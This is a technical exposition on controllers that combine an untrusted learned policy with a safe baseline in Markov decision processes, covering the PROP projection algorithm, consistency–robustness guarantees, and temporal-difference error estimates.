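# Setting trust in a learned policy from temporal-difference errors in Markov decision processes

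## A learned policy, a safe baseline and the question of how far to trust

Learning-augmented control is the study of controllers that use a machine-learned policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, without relying on it completely. The learned policy may be excellent or badly wrong, and usually nobody can be sure which before using it. The alternative is a baseline policy, typically drawn from classical control theory, which is seldom excellent but has a proven limit on how badly it can perform. At every step the controller has to decide how closely to follow the learned policy. One method is to check the cost forecasts behind that policy. The controller follows the learned policy closely while costs turn out roughly as forecast, and moves towards the baseline if they keep coming out higher.

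Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, tried this method on a simulated robot that moves in a plane and has to follow a path it does not know in advance. Each step adds 0.2 times the robot's velocity to its position and 0.2 times its chosen acceleration to its velocity, so an acceleration chosen now changes the position only two steps later. The cost is quadratic in the robot's state and action, so it rises steeply when the robot strays far or accelerates hard. The learned policy is a neural network trained by deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on up to 1,000 practice episodes of 100 steps. The baseline is model predictive control, which plans ahead from the known laws of motion and here assumes that future disturbances are zero. Li and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the dynamics, the baseline's cost never exceeds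 a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable cost.

In the theory, the controller gets only one run, with no practice or resets, and an early mistake leaves the robot in a worse state for the rest of the run.

### The decision problem

The mathematical model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of steps $T$, numbered $0$ to $T-1$. At step $t$ the controller sees a state $x_t$ (for the robot, its tracking error and its velocity, each in two directions). It picks an action $u_t$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, pays a cost $c_t(x_t,u_t)$ and moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, a random draw from the probability distribution $P_t(\cdot\mid x_t,u_t)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action only, whatever happened earlier. The subscript $t$ on $c_t$ and $P_t$ allows both to change during the run, so the process is time-varying. A policy $\pi$ has the expected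 total cost

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\big(x_t,\pi_t(x_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_t(x_t)$ is the action that the policy assigns to state $x_t$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draws. Li and colleagues also require $\mathcal{U}$ to be convex: every point on the straight line between two allowed actions is itself an allowed action. Without this a controller could not act partly on one policy's advice and partly on the other's. If the choices are discrete, they treat a probability distribution over the choices as the action.

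The best possible behaviour has a recursive description, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*_t(x,u)=c_t(x,u)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_t(\cdot\mid x,u)}\big[V^*_{t+1}(x')\big],\qquad V^*_t(x)=\min_{v\in\mathcal{U}}Q^*_t(x,v),\qquad V^*_T(x)=0.$$

Here $V^*_t(x)$, the optimal value function, is the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ at step $t$ until the end of the run. The optimal Q-value $Q^*_t(x,u)$ is the same quantity when the controller must take action $u$ first and then acts optimally. No cost is incurred after the run ends, so the value at $T$ is zero, and one can compute the earlier values by working backwards from there.

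For example, suppose action A has an immediate cost of 2 and leads with equal probability to a state with a remaining cost of 4 or one with a remaining cost of 10. The equation gives A a Q-value of $2+7=9$. Action B has an immediate cost of 5 and always leads to a state with a remaining cost of 3, so its Q-value is 8. B is the better action, even though its immediate cost is more than twice A's.

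The learned policies considered here are value-based. Training produces an estimate $\widetilde{Q}_t(x,u)$ of the optimal Q-value, and the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, $\widetilde{u}_t\in\arg\min_v\widetilde{Q}_t(x_t,v)$. If the estimate puts the bad state after action A at 6 instead of 10, the forecast for A drops to 7, the policy picks A, and the expected cost is 1 higher than necessary. Some errors do no harm. If both forecasts are 3 too high, at 12 and 11, the policy still picks B. In general, if no forecast in a state is off by more than $e$, the expected cost of the chosen action is at most $2e$ higher than that of the best one, because the estimate can be at most $e$ too low for the chosen action and at most $e$ too high for the best action.

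### Why the learned policy comes without a guarantee

Li and colleagues call the learned policy untrusted, meaning that it lacks performance guarantees, however well it did in training. The causes they give include changing environments and biased training data.

In robotics, the most familiar problem is the difference between the simulator and the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys its sources. For example, battery voltage drops under load and with age, so the motors deliver less torque than in simulation and the robot falls short of the motion it needs. A wrong value for friction or inertia makes it overshoot. A policy can also score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, so a very good training score is weaker evidence than it looks.

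Even an accurate simulator would not guarantee that a learned policy stays trustworthy, because conditions change after training ends. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe the usual practice as train-then-fix, in which engineers train a policy, freeze it and deploy it, while hardware ages, seasons change, goals shift and the policy's own actions alter its surroundings. The paper proposes that deployed policies keep learning, and supports this with a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and a ride-hailing service that makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. A robot with one run of a few hundred steps gets far less feedback, but it may still get enough to judge whether the frozen policy deserves trust, which requires much less learning than a new policy would.

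Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, point out that most learned systems minimise average loss, which can allow large errors on a few unusual inputs, and that the standard guarantees hold only if training and test examples come from the same distribution. The training target may also have been wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated test that passes a robot for inserting a part to the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. An estimate trained against such a test would accurately forecast whether the robot passes it, rather than whether the part would hold.

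Approximation error is a further problem, because the robot's states and actions are continuous and a network trained on a finite sample of them has to interpolate. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, regard value estimates from deep reinforcement learning in a simulator as liable to be grossly inaccurate, since the procedures that produce them have few provable guarantees. Errors also compound in closed loop, because a slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state slightly outside the training data, where the next forecast is likely to be worse. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even minor shifts that an observer would not notice may push a policy beyond the region its training supports.

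After each action, the controller observes the cost incurred and the state reached. It does not observe the transition probabilities $P_t$ or what would have happened under a different action. The Bellman equation requires an average over all possible next states, but the controller gets a single draw. It cannot repeat the step to collect more draws, because there is only one run and the probabilities may have changed by the time it returns to a similar state. A higher cost than forecast may therefore reflect a bad forecast or bad luck.

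### Regret, ratio, consistency and robustness

Let $J^*$ be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve in the given process. Li and colleagues compare a policy with this optimum in two ways:

$$\text{dynamic regret}=J(\pi)-J^*,\qquad\text{ratio of expectations}=\frac{J(\pi)}{J^*}.$$

If the optimal cost is 100 and the baseline's average cost is 150, the baseline has a dynamic regret of 50 and a ratio of expectations of 1.5. A learned policy with a perfect value estimate has a cost of 100, so its regret is 0 and its ratio is 1. If the environment changes so that the same policy's cost rises to 900 while the optimum stays at 100, its regret becomes 800 and its ratio becomes 9.

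Dynamic regret has a convenient breakdown into steps. By the Bellman equation, the expected cost paid at step $t$ equals the expected value of $Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_{t+1}(x_{t+1})$. Summing over the run and subtracting $J^*$, which is just $V^*_0(x_0)$, pairs each Q-value with the optimal value of the same state:

$$J(\pi)-J^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_t(x_t)\big].$$

Each term is the expected loss from taking $u_t$ in state $x_t$ instead of the best action. An action's Q-value already includes its later consequences, so no loss is counted twice. Given the $2e$ bound above, a learned policy whose forecasts are off by at most $e$ everywhere therefore has a dynamic regret of at most $2eT$.

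Both measures are averages, so they are not ideal for a controller that has only one run. A policy that costs 90 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,090 in the remaining run has an expected cost of 100. Both measures rate it the same as a policy that costs 100 every time. Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2022), in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*, raise this objection for problems where the aim is a high reward. In one of their examples, the choice with the better ratio of expectations almost always yields nothing. They propose computing the ratio for each outcome and then averaging those ratios. Li and colleagues keep the ratio of expectations, so their guarantees hold only on average.

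The two guarantees, consistency and robustness, depend on the total error $\varepsilon$ of the value estimate, which is a sum over the steps of the run. Each step adds the largest gap between $\widetilde{Q}_t$ and $Q^*_t$ over all states and actions, plus the largest gap between their minimum values over all states. An algorithm is $k$-consistent if, when $\varepsilon=0$, its ratio of expectations is at most $k$ in every Markov decision process of the class considered. It is $l$-robust if the ratio is at most $l$ for every $\varepsilon$. A controller that always follows the learned policy is 1-consistent but has no useful robustness. One that always follows a baseline with a worst-case ratio of 1.5 is 1.5-robust, but it gains nothing from a perfect estimate. Ideally, an algorithm would be both 1-consistent and 1.5-robust.

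A consistency guarantee requires the forecasts to be right, which is a stronger condition than choosing the right actions. The policy whose forecasts were all 3 too high chose the right action every time, but its $\varepsilon$ is positive, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Both terms come from work on online algorithms, which must make decisions before seeing the whole input. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, explain them with the example of a skier who does not know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs, say, 10. With no forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, and never pay more than twice the lowest possible cost in hindsight. A skier who trusts a forecast of 5 days rents throughout, and pays 200 instead of 10 if the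 season lasts 200 days.

Kumar and colleagues hedge with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least 10 days, the skier buys on day $10\lambda$, and otherwise on day $10/\lambda$ (rounded up in each case). This rule is $(1+\lambda)$-consistent and $(1+1/\lambda)$-robust. At $\lambda=1/2$, the skier with the bad forecast buys on day 20 and pays 29 in all. The two guarantees are then 1.5 and 3, so the rule beats the factor of 2 when the forecast is right but not in the worst case. A smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the forecast, which improves consistency and worsens robustness, and the skier must choose $\lambda$ before the season starts.

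Sources differ slightly on the origin of the two terms. Kumar and colleagues say that Lykouris and Vassilvitskii introduced the concepts, while *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) credits the 2018 paper with first defining them in this context, and notes that exact definitions still vary. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii themselves use "robust" for an algorithm that improves as its predictions improve, and "competitive" for the worst-case guarantee. The ratios also use different benchmarks, since the skier's ratio compares the cost with that of the best choice in hindsight, whereas the ratio of expectations compares it with that of the best policy that knows the probabilities but cannot see the draws in advance.

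### Advice with and without its forecasts

Most of this literature treats the learned component as a black box. In the control problem, black-box advice consists only of the suggested action $\widetilde{u}_t$, while grey-box advice also includes the value estimate $\widetilde{Q}_t$ that produced the suggestion. The robot receives an acceleration in both cases, but grey-box advice also gives it a forecast of the remaining cost, perhaps 40 if it takes the suggested acceleration and 55 if it takes the baseline's.

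The controller can check a forecast against what happens next. Suppose the robot's forecast is a remaining cost of 40, and its next step costs 2. If the forecast from the new state is 38, the numbers agree. If it is 45, the total is 47, and the difference of 7 is called the estimated temporal-difference error. With only an acceleration, the robot can observe the resulting cost but has no forecast to compare it with.

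Golowich and Moitra had already studied value estimates as advice, for processes with finitely many states and actions that the learner can run through many times. They showed that if the estimate never undervalues the best action, the learner's regret depends on the number of state-action pairs the estimate gets badly wrong rather than on the total number of pairs. This result relies heavily on repetition, because the learner can explore early and correct the estimate later. A controller with only one run has no later episode in which to use what it has learned.

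For that harder case, Li and colleagues claim that a controller that sees the value estimate can achieve a better combination of consistency and robustness than one that sees only the action. With a suitable tuning parameter and a well-behaved baseline, they claim a consistency of 1 and a robustness that approaches the baseline's own worst-case ratio as the run gets longer. In the example where the baseline's ratio is 1.5, consistency would be 1 and robustness would be barely above 1.5 for a long run, leaving almost no trade-off between them.

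## What a fixed level of trust costs

The simplest way to combine the two policies is to choose a level of trust before the run and keep it. This needs only the two suggested actions, so it works with black-box advice. Li and colleagues analyse it as one version of their algorithm, the projection pursuit policy (PROP). The other version also uses the forecasts and changes the level of trust during the run. Both versions use the level of trust to choose an action in the same way.

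### From two suggestions to one action

At step $t$ the baseline suggests an action $\bar u_t$ and the learned policy suggests $\widetilde u_t$. The distance between them, $\eta_t=\|\widetilde u_t-\bar u_t\|$, is the action gap. PROP also has a trust budget $R_t\ge 0$, which limits how far its own action may lie from the baseline's. (Li and colleagues call it the robustness budget.) Among the actions within that limit, PROP takes the one closest to the learned action:

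$$u_t=\arg\min_{v\in\mathcal U}\|\widetilde u_t-v\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v-\bar u_t\|\le R_t.$$

The actions within the limit form a ball around $\bar u_t$, and the operation is a projection onto that ball. If the learned action lies inside the ball, PROP takes it unchanged. Otherwise PROP starts at the baseline's action, moves straight towards the learned one and stops after a distance of $R_t$. No action in the ball is closer to the learned one. By the triangle inequality, every action within $R_t$ of $\bar u_t$ is at least $\eta_t-R_t$ from $\widetilde u_t$, and the stopping point is exactly that far away. The projection is therefore a weighted average of the two suggestions:

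$$u_t=\lambda_t\,\widetilde u_t+(1-\lambda_t)\,\bar u_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min\{1,\;R_t/\eta_t\}.$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ is the trust coefficient. For example, if the baseline's acceleration is $(0,0)$ and the learned policy's is $(3,4)$, the gap is 5. A budget of 2 then gives a coefficient of 0.4 and an acceleration of $(1.2,1.6)$. With some norms, several actions within the budget are equally close to the learned one, and Li and colleagues choose the one on the straight line between the two policies' actions. If the gap is zero, the coefficient makes no difference.

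The same approach works for discrete choices if the action is a probability distribution. Suppose a robot can only turn left or right, the baseline always turns left, and the learned policy always turns right. As distributions over (left, right), these are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the gap is 2. A budget of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.25, so the robot turns right with probability 0.25, with a new random draw at every step.

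One could also pick one of the two policies at random at the start and follow it for the whole run. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of mixture for online algorithms in general. The mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of the two policies' total costs. If the cost of following the predictions has no upper limit, the mixture's expected cost has none either, however small the chance of choosing them. PROP instead keeps its action close to the baseline's at every step, which limits the cost as long as the baseline can recover from small deviations.

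For fixed trust, Li and colleagues set $R_t=\lambda\eta_t$, with a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 chosen before the run, so the trust coefficient is always $\lambda$. With a constant budget, the controller would instead follow the learned action completely when the two suggestions were close and hold back only when they were far apart.

### A one-state example

A very small example is enough to show what fixed trust costs. There is one state and a run of $T$ steps, and the action $u$ is a number from 0 to 1. The baseline always plays $u=0$ and the learned policy always plays $u=1$. The environment is one of two kinds:

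$$\text{matching: } c(u)=3-2u,\qquad\qquad \text{shifted: } c(u)=1+2u.$$

The learned policy has the same value estimate in both:

$$\widetilde Q_t(u)=(T-t)+2(1-u).$$

In the matching environment this estimate is exact. The best action is $u=1$, which costs 1 a step, and $T-t$ steps remain at step $t$, counting the current one. Acting optimally therefore costs $T-t$, and playing $u$ now instead of 1 adds $2(1-u)$. In the shifted environment the best action is $u=0$, which also costs 1 a step, and the true Q-value is $(T-t)+2u$. The estimate's minimum is still correct at $T-t$, but it occurs at $u=1$ instead of $u=0$. The largest error in the Q-value is 2 at every step, and the minimum values agree, so the total error $\varepsilon$ is $2T$.

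A controller with fixed trust $\lambda$ plays $u=\lambda$ at every step. Its cost per step is $3-2\lambda$ in the matching environment, which is $2(1-\lambda)$ above the minimum, and $1+2\lambda$ in the shifted environment, which is $2\lambda$ above the minimum. With $\lambda=0.75$ and 100 steps, the dynamic regret is 50 in the matching environment and 150 in the shifted one. The regrets in the two environments add up to 2 per step for any $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ only shifts regret from one environment to the other.

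If the environment is matching with probability $q$, the expected loss per step is $2q(1-\lambda)+2(1-q)\lambda$. This is linear in $\lambda$, so full trust is best when $q$ is above one half and no trust is best when it is below. A moderate $\lambda$ never gives a lower expected loss than the better of these extremes, but a cautious person might still choose $\lambda=0.5$ because it guarantees a loss of 1 per step, while either extreme risks a loss of 2.

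The best fixed $\lambda$ thus depends on how good the learned policy is. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) raises the same problem for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the advice consists of predicted disturbances. Choosing the best $\lambda$ there requires outside knowledge of how good the predictions are, which is often unavailable.

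### The baseline has to recover from deviations

In the one-state example, an action affects only the cost of its own step. Usually an action also changes the next state, and then averaging two good policies can produce a very bad one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear controllers in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, an earlier paper from an overlapping group. Their result applies to systems with at least two dimensions and as many independent controls. For any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any linear controller, there is a second linear controller that stabilises the system by itself but makes it unstable when averaged with the first.

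In one example, the state is a pair of numbers $(a,b)$, the aim is to bring both to zero, and an action can change each number by any amount. One controller moves $(a,b)$ to $(4b,0)$ and the other moves it to $(0,4a)$. Either controller reaches $(0,0)$ within two steps from any starting point. The equal average of their actions moves $(a,b)$ to $(2b,2a)$, so the state doubles in size at every step. Any fixed $\lambda$ between about 0.07 and 0.93 makes the state grow without limit.

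Here the action gap grows with the state, and so does a budget of $\lambda$ times the gap. Li and colleagues rule out this growth in the 2023 paper by assuming that the action set is bounded. They use $\gamma$, the largest norm of an action, as an upper limit on the gap. (Two actions can be up to $2\gamma$ apart, but this changes only constants.) A bounded action set is not enough by itself, because many small deviations can still add up. The baseline must also make the effect of each deviation fade.

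They call this property Wasserstein robustness, after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If one pictures each distribution as a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Now suppose two copies of the system have state-action distributions $\rho$ and $\rho'$ at step $t_1$, and the baseline controls both copies from then on. The baseline is Wasserstein-robust if, at every later step $t_2$, the distributions $\rho_{t_2}$ and $\rho'_{t_2}$ satisfy

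$$W(\rho_{t_2},\rho'_{t_2})\le s(t_2-t_1)\,W(\rho,\rho'),\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}s(k)\le C_s,$$

where the constant $C_s$ does not grow with the length of the run. The inequality only has to hold for starting distributions at most $\gamma$ apart, because PROP cannot deviate further than that in one step.

The number $s(k)$ is the fraction of a deviation that can remain after $k$ steps, and $C_s$ is the total effect of a deviation over the rest of the run. If the baseline halves any deviation at every step, $C_s$ is at most 2. If it removes 1% a step, $C_s$ approaches 100 as the run gets longer. If it never corrects a deviation, $C_s$ is $T$ and the baseline fails the condition. Control theory usually requires contraction, which means that deviations shrink at a geometric rate. Li and colleagues' condition is looser and allows any rate with a finite sum. In the one-state example, $C_s$ is 1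 because a deviation has no effect after its own step.

Predictive control satisfies the condition in linear systems with quadratic costs, even if the system changes over time. Li and colleagues prove this for baselines with a long enough planning horizon, assuming that the system matrices are bounded, the cost weights are neither too large nor too close to zero, and some controller can stabilise the system. The condition holds because two copies of the robot face the same disturbances, which cancel out in the difference between the copies. That difference moves like a robot with no disturbances, which predictive control steers to its target at a geometric rate.

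The same theorem limits how far the state can stray. With disturbances of size at most $d$, controls of strength at most $b$, a decay rate $\rho<1$ and a budget that never exceeds $\overline R$, a run that starts at zero satisfies

$$\|x_t\|\le\frac{C\,(d+b\overline R)}{1-\rho}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the system. Following the learned policy within the budget therefore does no more harm to this limit than an additional disturbance of size $b\overline R$.

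The theorem's limit on the baseline's own ratio of expectations is much less useful. It grows roughly with the fourth power of $C$ and is inversely proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$. If the limits on the system matrices and on the cost weights all equal 1, it exceeds 40,000. The real ratio may well be far smaller, so in practice the theorem shows that the ratio is limited but gives little indication of its size.

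Finite processes satisfy the condition if the baseline makes them mix. Suppose there are $n$ states and, under the baseline, every state leads to every state (itself included) with probability at least $\alpha$ in one step. Then the difference between two distributions over states is multiplied by at most $1-n\alpha$ at each step. With 4 states and $\alpha=0.1$, this factor is 0.6. Two copies of the process in different states can then have their random draws coupled so that they land in the same state at the next step with probability at least 0.4, and they can move together from then on. Li and colleagues note that a similar result, with slower decay, holds if some transitions take several steps.

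The mixing condition excludes processes in which one wrong action can do permanent damage, which is the case that matters most for many safety problems. If the robot can fall over and the baseline cannot get it up again, a single deviation may raise the cost of every later step. Then $s(k)$ does not decay, $C_s$ grows with $T$, and the guarantees below no longer apply.

### Two limits on the loss

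Li and colleagues use two lemmas to prove their guarantees. The perturbation lemma compares PROP's cost with the baseline's, and the projection lemma compares each of PROP's actions with the best one.

For the perturbation lemma, let $H_\tau$ be the expected total cost of following PROP for the first $\tau$ steps and the baseline afterwards. Then $H_0$ is the cost of the baseline, $H_T$ is the cost of PROP, and $H_T - H_0$ is the sum of the differences $H_{\tau+1} - H_\tau$. The controllers that define $H_\tau$ and $H_{\tau+1}$ behave identically before step $\tau$. Their actions differ by at most $R_\tau$ at step $\tau$, and both follow the baseline after that. By Wasserstein robustness, at most $s(t-\tau)$ times that difference remains at step $t$.

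The lemma also needs the costs to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the state and action changes the cost by at most a constant $L_C$ times the size of the change. The deviation at step $\tau$ therefore adds at most $L_C\,s(t-\tau)\,\mathbb E[R_\tau]$ to the expected cost at step $t$. Summing over the later steps gives $L_C C_s\,\mathbb E[R_\tau]$, and summing over $\tau$ gives the lemma:

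$$J(\text{PROP})-J(\bar\pi)\le L_C\,C_s\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E[R_t],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the baseline policy. (This is for the simplest version of the Wasserstein distance. Other versions replace $\mathbb E[R_t]$ with a different average of the budget.)

Quadratic costs are not globally Lipschitz continuous, because they get steeper without limit as the state moves away from the target. Predictive control keeps the state bounded, so Li and colleagues can restrict the analysis to a bounded region, where the costs are Lipschitz continuous.

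In the one-state example, $L_C=2$, $C_s=1$ and $R_t=\lambda$, so the lemma bounds PROP's extra cost over the baseline by $2\lambda T$. PROP incurs exactly this extra cost in the shifted environment, but in the matching environment its cost is $2\lambda T$ lower than the baseline's. The lemma does not capture this improvement because its bound depends only on the size of a deviation, not on whether the deviation raises or lowers the cost.

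The projection lemma uses the value estimate. At each step, the loss from taking $u_t$ instead of the best action is $Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_t(x_t)$, as in the breakdown of dynamic regret above. Adding and subtracting forecasts gives

$$Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_t(x_t)=\Big[\widetilde Q_t(x_t,u_t)-\min_v\widetilde Q_t(x_t,v)\Big]+\mu_t,$$

$$\mu_t=\Big[\min_v\widetilde Q_t(x_t,v)-V^*_t(x_t)\Big]-\Big[\widetilde Q_t(x_t,u_t)-Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)\Big].$$

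The bracket in the upper line is the forecast loss from not following the learned policy completely. PROP's action is $\eta_t-R_t$ away from the learned action if the budget is smaller than the gap, and equal to it otherwise. If changing the action changes the forecast by at most $L_Q$ times the distance, the forecast loss is at most $L_Q$ times the remaining distance. This gives the lemma:

$$Q^*_t(x_t,u_t)-V^*_t(x_t)\le L_Q\,[\eta_t-R_t]^+ +\mu_t,$$

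where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The term $\mu_t$ is the error in the forecast for the best action minus the error in the forecast for the action taken. Its sum over the run is at most the total error $\varepsilon$, and it vanishes if the estimate is perfect.

In the matching environment, $\mu_t=0$ and $L_Q=2$, so the lemma bounds the loss per step by $2(1-\lambda)$, which is the exact loss. In the shifted environment, the forecast for the best action is correct, but the forecast for $u=\lambda$ is too high by $2-4\lambda$. This gives $\mu_t=4\lambda-2$ and a bound of $2(1-\lambda)+4\lambda-2=2\lambda$, which is also the exact loss. For $\lambda$ below one half, $\mu_t$ is negative even though the estimate is wrong, because the estimate overstates the benefit of following the learned policy and the controller loses less than forecast.

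Li and colleagues point out that the projection lemma also holds for a controller that picks the action with the lowest forecast inside the ball. Such a controller would have to search at every step, which can be slow if the estimate has several local minima. Projection takes much less computation, and a controller with black-box advice can use it too.

### What fixed trust can guarantee

With fixed trust the budget is $\lambda\eta_t$, which is at most $\lambda\gamma$, and the distance left to the learned action is at most $(1-\lambda)\gamma$. Let $\mathrm{ROB}$ be the baseline's worst-case ratio of expectations. Putting these limits into the two lemmas and summing over the run gives Li and colleagues' Theorem 5.1:

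$$\text{dynamic regret}\le\min\Big\{O(\varepsilon)+O\big((1-\lambda)\gamma T\big),\;\;O\big((\mathrm{ROB}-1+\lambda\gamma)T\big)\Big\}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors such as $L_Q$, $L_C$ and $C_s$. The bound is the smaller of two terms because each lemma gives a separate limit on the same regret.

Even when the estimate is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), the limit on regret grows in proportion to $T$ for any $\lambda$ below 1. A tighter proof could not remove this growth, because the regret in the matching environment is exactly $2(1-\lambda)T$. The controller there holds back as much at the last step as at the first, even if every forecast has been correct.

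Dividing the regret by the optimal cost leads to Theorem 5.2. PROP with fixed trust is

$$\big(1+O((1-\lambda)\gamma)\big)\text{-consistent}\quad\text{and}\quad\big(\mathrm{ROB}+O(\lambda\gamma)\big)\text{-robust}.$$

Full trust removes the first penalty, and no trust removes the second.

The division assumes that the optimal total cost grows in proportion to $T$, which the paper does not state clearly. Li and colleagues require only that every cost be positive. Suppose the best action costs $2^{-t}$ at step $t$. Every cost is positive, but the optimal total stays below 2 for any $T$, so a regret proportional to $T$ makes the ratio grow without limit. The theorem holds if every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, as in the one-state example.

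The robustness penalty is also proportional to a hidden constant, $C_s$, the total effect of a deviation. If the baseline removes only 1% of a deviation per step, $C_s$ is near 100, and even a small $\lambda$ allows a large penalty in the worst case. The controller can therefore follow uncertain advice more closely when the baseline recovers quickly.

Theorem 5.3 shows that PROP with fixed trust cannot be both $(1+o((1-\lambda)\gamma))$-consistent and $(\mathrm{ROB}+o(\lambda\gamma))$-robust, where $o(\cdot)$ stands for a quantity of smaller order than its argument. In other words, the penalties in Theorem 5.2 cannot both be of a smaller order. The paper's introduction and the last line of the proof swap the terms $\lambda\gamma$ and $(1-\lambda)\gamma$. The version here matches Theorem 5.2.

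The proof includes only the claim that suitable costs and forecasts exist, but changing the one-state example gives explicit ones. The change is needed because the baseline and the learned policy both have a worst ratio of 3 over the original pair of environments. Full trust would therefore be 1-consistent and 3-robust on that pair, with no penalty.

Now let the action range from $-1$ to 1, with the matching cost still $3-2u$ and the shifted cost now $3+2u$. The best action costs 1 in either environment ($u=1$ under the matching cost and $u=-1$ under the shifted one), and the baseline's $u=0$ always costs 3, so $\mathrm{ROB}=3$. With fixed trust, the ratio is $1+2(1-\lambda)$ when the forecasts are right and $3+2\lambda$ under the shifted cost. Since $\gamma=1$, the penalties $2(1-\lambda)$ and $2\lambda$ are exactly as large as Theorem 5.2 allows, and no choice of $\lambda$ makes both small.

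This does not show that black-box advice is inherently inferior. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a trade-off between consistency and robustness is tight only if a lower bound rules out every better combination in the same model. Theorem 5.3 covers only PROP with a fixed $\lambda$, but a black-box controller may use any other rule, including one that reacts to the costs incurred so far.

In the example with actions from $-1$ to 1, a controller without any forecasts can do much better than fixed trust. It plays $u=0$ once and $u=1$ once, then repeats whichever had the lower cost. In the matching environment its total cost is $T+2$, a ratio of $1+2/T$. When the costs are $3+2u$, its total cost is $3T+2$, a ratio of $3+2/T$. The $2/T$ term in both ratios vanishes as $T$ grows. This works because there is only one state and the costs never change, so it is no substitute for a method that handles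 time-varying processes. Still, the controller uses only black-box advice and avoids the trade-off in Theorem 5.3.

A better rule can also help without any such trial period. *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (2025) studies algorithms that must divide each item among possible partners as soon as it arrives. Its algorithms take advice and achieve better combinations of consistency and robustness than a fixed coin-flip mix, across the entire range of robustness. Li and colleagues list the lack of analysis of more general black-box procedures as a limitation. They compare only grey-box advice with an adaptive budget against black-box advice with a fixed $\lambda$, so part of the improvement may come simply from adapting, which some black-box methods can also do.

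## What a temporal-difference error measures

A controller with grey-box advice can check each forecast against the cost that follows and the forecast from the new state. The temporal-difference error is the mismatch, which comes partly from wrong forecasts and partly from the randomness of the transition.

### The exact error and its estimate

Suppose the controller took action $u_{t-1}$ in state $x_{t-1}$. Write $\widetilde V_t(x)=\min_v\widetilde Q_t(x,v)$ for the forecast from state $x$ when the controller takes the learned action there. No cost remains after the run, so $\widetilde V_T=0$. If all forecasts were correct, the Bellman equation would make $\widetilde Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})$ equal to the immediate cost plus the average forecast from the next state. The exact temporal-difference error is the gap between the two:

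$$\mathrm{TD}_t=c_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x_{t-1},u_{t-1})}\big[\widetilde V_t(x')\big]-\widetilde Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1}).$$

Other works, such as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), call this quantity the Bellman error or Bellman residual.

In the earlier example, action A costs 2 and leads with equal probability to a state with a remaining cost of 4 or one with a remaining cost of 10, an average of 7. If the estimate is correct for both states and is 9 for A, the exact error is $2+7-9=0$. If it is still correct for both states but is 7 for A, the exact error is $2+7-7=2$.

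The 7 in the middle of the first sum is an average, and the controller can compute it only if it knows that the two states are equally likely. Li and colleagues do not use the exact error because it requires complete knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Jia and Zhou, 2021) describes the Bellman error as an average of temporal differences over infinitely many runs, which nobody can compute from samples alone.

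The estimated temporal-difference error replaces the average with the one next state that the controller observes:

$$\delta_t=c_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})+\widetilde V_t(x_t)-\widetilde Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1}).$$

The controller has every term on the right when it reaches $x_t$, before it chooses $u_t$. The first error, $\delta_1$, is available after one step, and the last, $\delta_T$, comes when the run is over, too late to influence any action. A positive error means that the cost plus the new forecast exceeds the old forecast.

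Although the forecast of 9 for action A is correct, the estimated error is never zero. It is $2+4-9=-3$ if the controller lands in the state with the lower forecast and $2+10-9=3$ if it lands in the state with the higher one.

Monte Carlo methods in reinforcement learning avoid relying on the new forecast by waiting until the end of the run and comparing the old forecast with the actual total. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that temporal-difference methods, like Monte Carlo methods, need no model of the environment, but they can compute their target at every step. They use the forecast from the new state in place of the costs still to come. A controller with a single run needs this speed, but it has to check one forecast from an untrusted estimate against another from the same estimate.

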